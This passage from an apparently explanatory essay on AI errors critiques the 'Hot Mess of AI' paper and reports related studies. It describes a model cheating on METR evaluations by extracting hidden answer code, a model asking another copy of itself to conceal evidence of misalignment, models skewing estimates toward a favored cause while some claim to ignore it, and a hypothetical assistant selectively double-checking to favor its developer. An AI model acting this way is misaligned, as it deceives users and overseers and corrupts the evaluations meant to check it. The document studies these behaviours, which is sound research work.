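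Someone replying on the paper's behalf agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. A commenter partly defended the paper, arguing that a very capable system with the wrong goal should usually fail the same way each time. Inconsistent errors would then be some evidence against this danger, though he considered that evidence extremely weak. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games is random, so a perfect player could seem incoherent.

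Even the main finding, that long attempts are less consistent, may have another explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. The inconsistency would then come from the questions, whichever model answered them.

*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes experiments to find out why a model's errors are inconsistent. If the model stops making an error when it is reminded of an important fact just before it decides, it had lost track of that fact. If it stops when it is given an explicit way to ask for more information, it had failed to look. Errors that remain after both changes may come from wrong values. In the vaccine example, the shop could repeat the one-hour limit just before the assistant chooses its tour. An assistant that wanted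 to protect the vaccines but had lost track of the limit should then change its plan. The proposals are untested, but the results would be more informative than the share of variance alone.

The halved estimate shows another weakness of that share. Before halving, all the error was variance, so the error-incoherence was 1. After halving, it fell to 1/1.25 = 0.8. The assistant's errors now look slightly more like those of a system with the wrong goal, although its estimates have improved and it is still trying to find short drives.

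Inconsistent errors can also favor someone. Suppose the assistant plans the same morning 30 times and chooses the developer's depot 18 times and various others the rest of the time. Much of its error could be variance, but the developer still gets far more business than it would by chance. To detect this, the shop needs to know whom each error benefits. Most of the tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* can't provide this information, because a wrong answer to a science question usually benefits nobody.

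### Cheating and convenient reasoning

Some mistakes do raise the model's score. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

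| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure gives a sensible estimate of what the model can do within the rules, but it does not distinguish a model that cheats from one that tries honestly and fails.

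The Codex test can distinguish them, even if the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. A user would presumably prefer an honest failure to a disguised one, and GPT-5.6 Sol is surely capable of writing that it did not find a solution. It is less clear whether the model always knew that its methods were unwelcome. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so some cases may be misunderstandings. But an honest misunderstanding would not explain other incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

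METR found it somewhat reassuring that this behavior was easy to see, since more dangerous tendencies would probably have been noticed too. If future models misbehave much less often, METR might become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection.

Reading a model's reasoning may not settle such cases, because training can distort the reasoning too. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) studied models whose training rewarded behavior that conflicted with their written principles. As training went on, the models increasingly misread or played down those principles in their reasoning to justify the rewarded behavior.

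Betley and colleagues observed similar reasoning when they asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate estimate but mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The researchers set the threshold at the median of the model's answers without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimate would favor the good cause half the time. GPT-5.6's estimates did so about 58% of the time, and those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 90%.

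In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimating the total number of giraffe spots, and a bet would help a good cause if its answer was below 40 million. Its first estimate was 54 million. It then assumed fewer and fewer spots per giraffe, called 48 million its honest answer, and settled on 36 million. Qwen and Gemini models often admitted that they were aiming for the good cause, while Claude models often claimed to be ignoring the bet.

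Any single step of this reasoning would be hard to object to, since 300 spots per giraffe may be as plausible as 450. The bias came partly from the models' tendency to reason longer when their first estimate was on the bad side of the threshold. In a small additional experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models also worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favored the recipient.

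An assistant can favor its developer in the same way without falsifying a calculation. Suppose the developer's depot is the better choice on 50 of 100 mornings and a rival's is better on the other 50. The assistant's first comparison is wrong on 10 mornings in each group, and a second check would always correct the error. If the assistant double-checks only when the rival's depot seems better, it corrects the 10 errors that favor the rival. The extra computation halves the number of errors, but the remaining 10 all send the van to the developer's depot.
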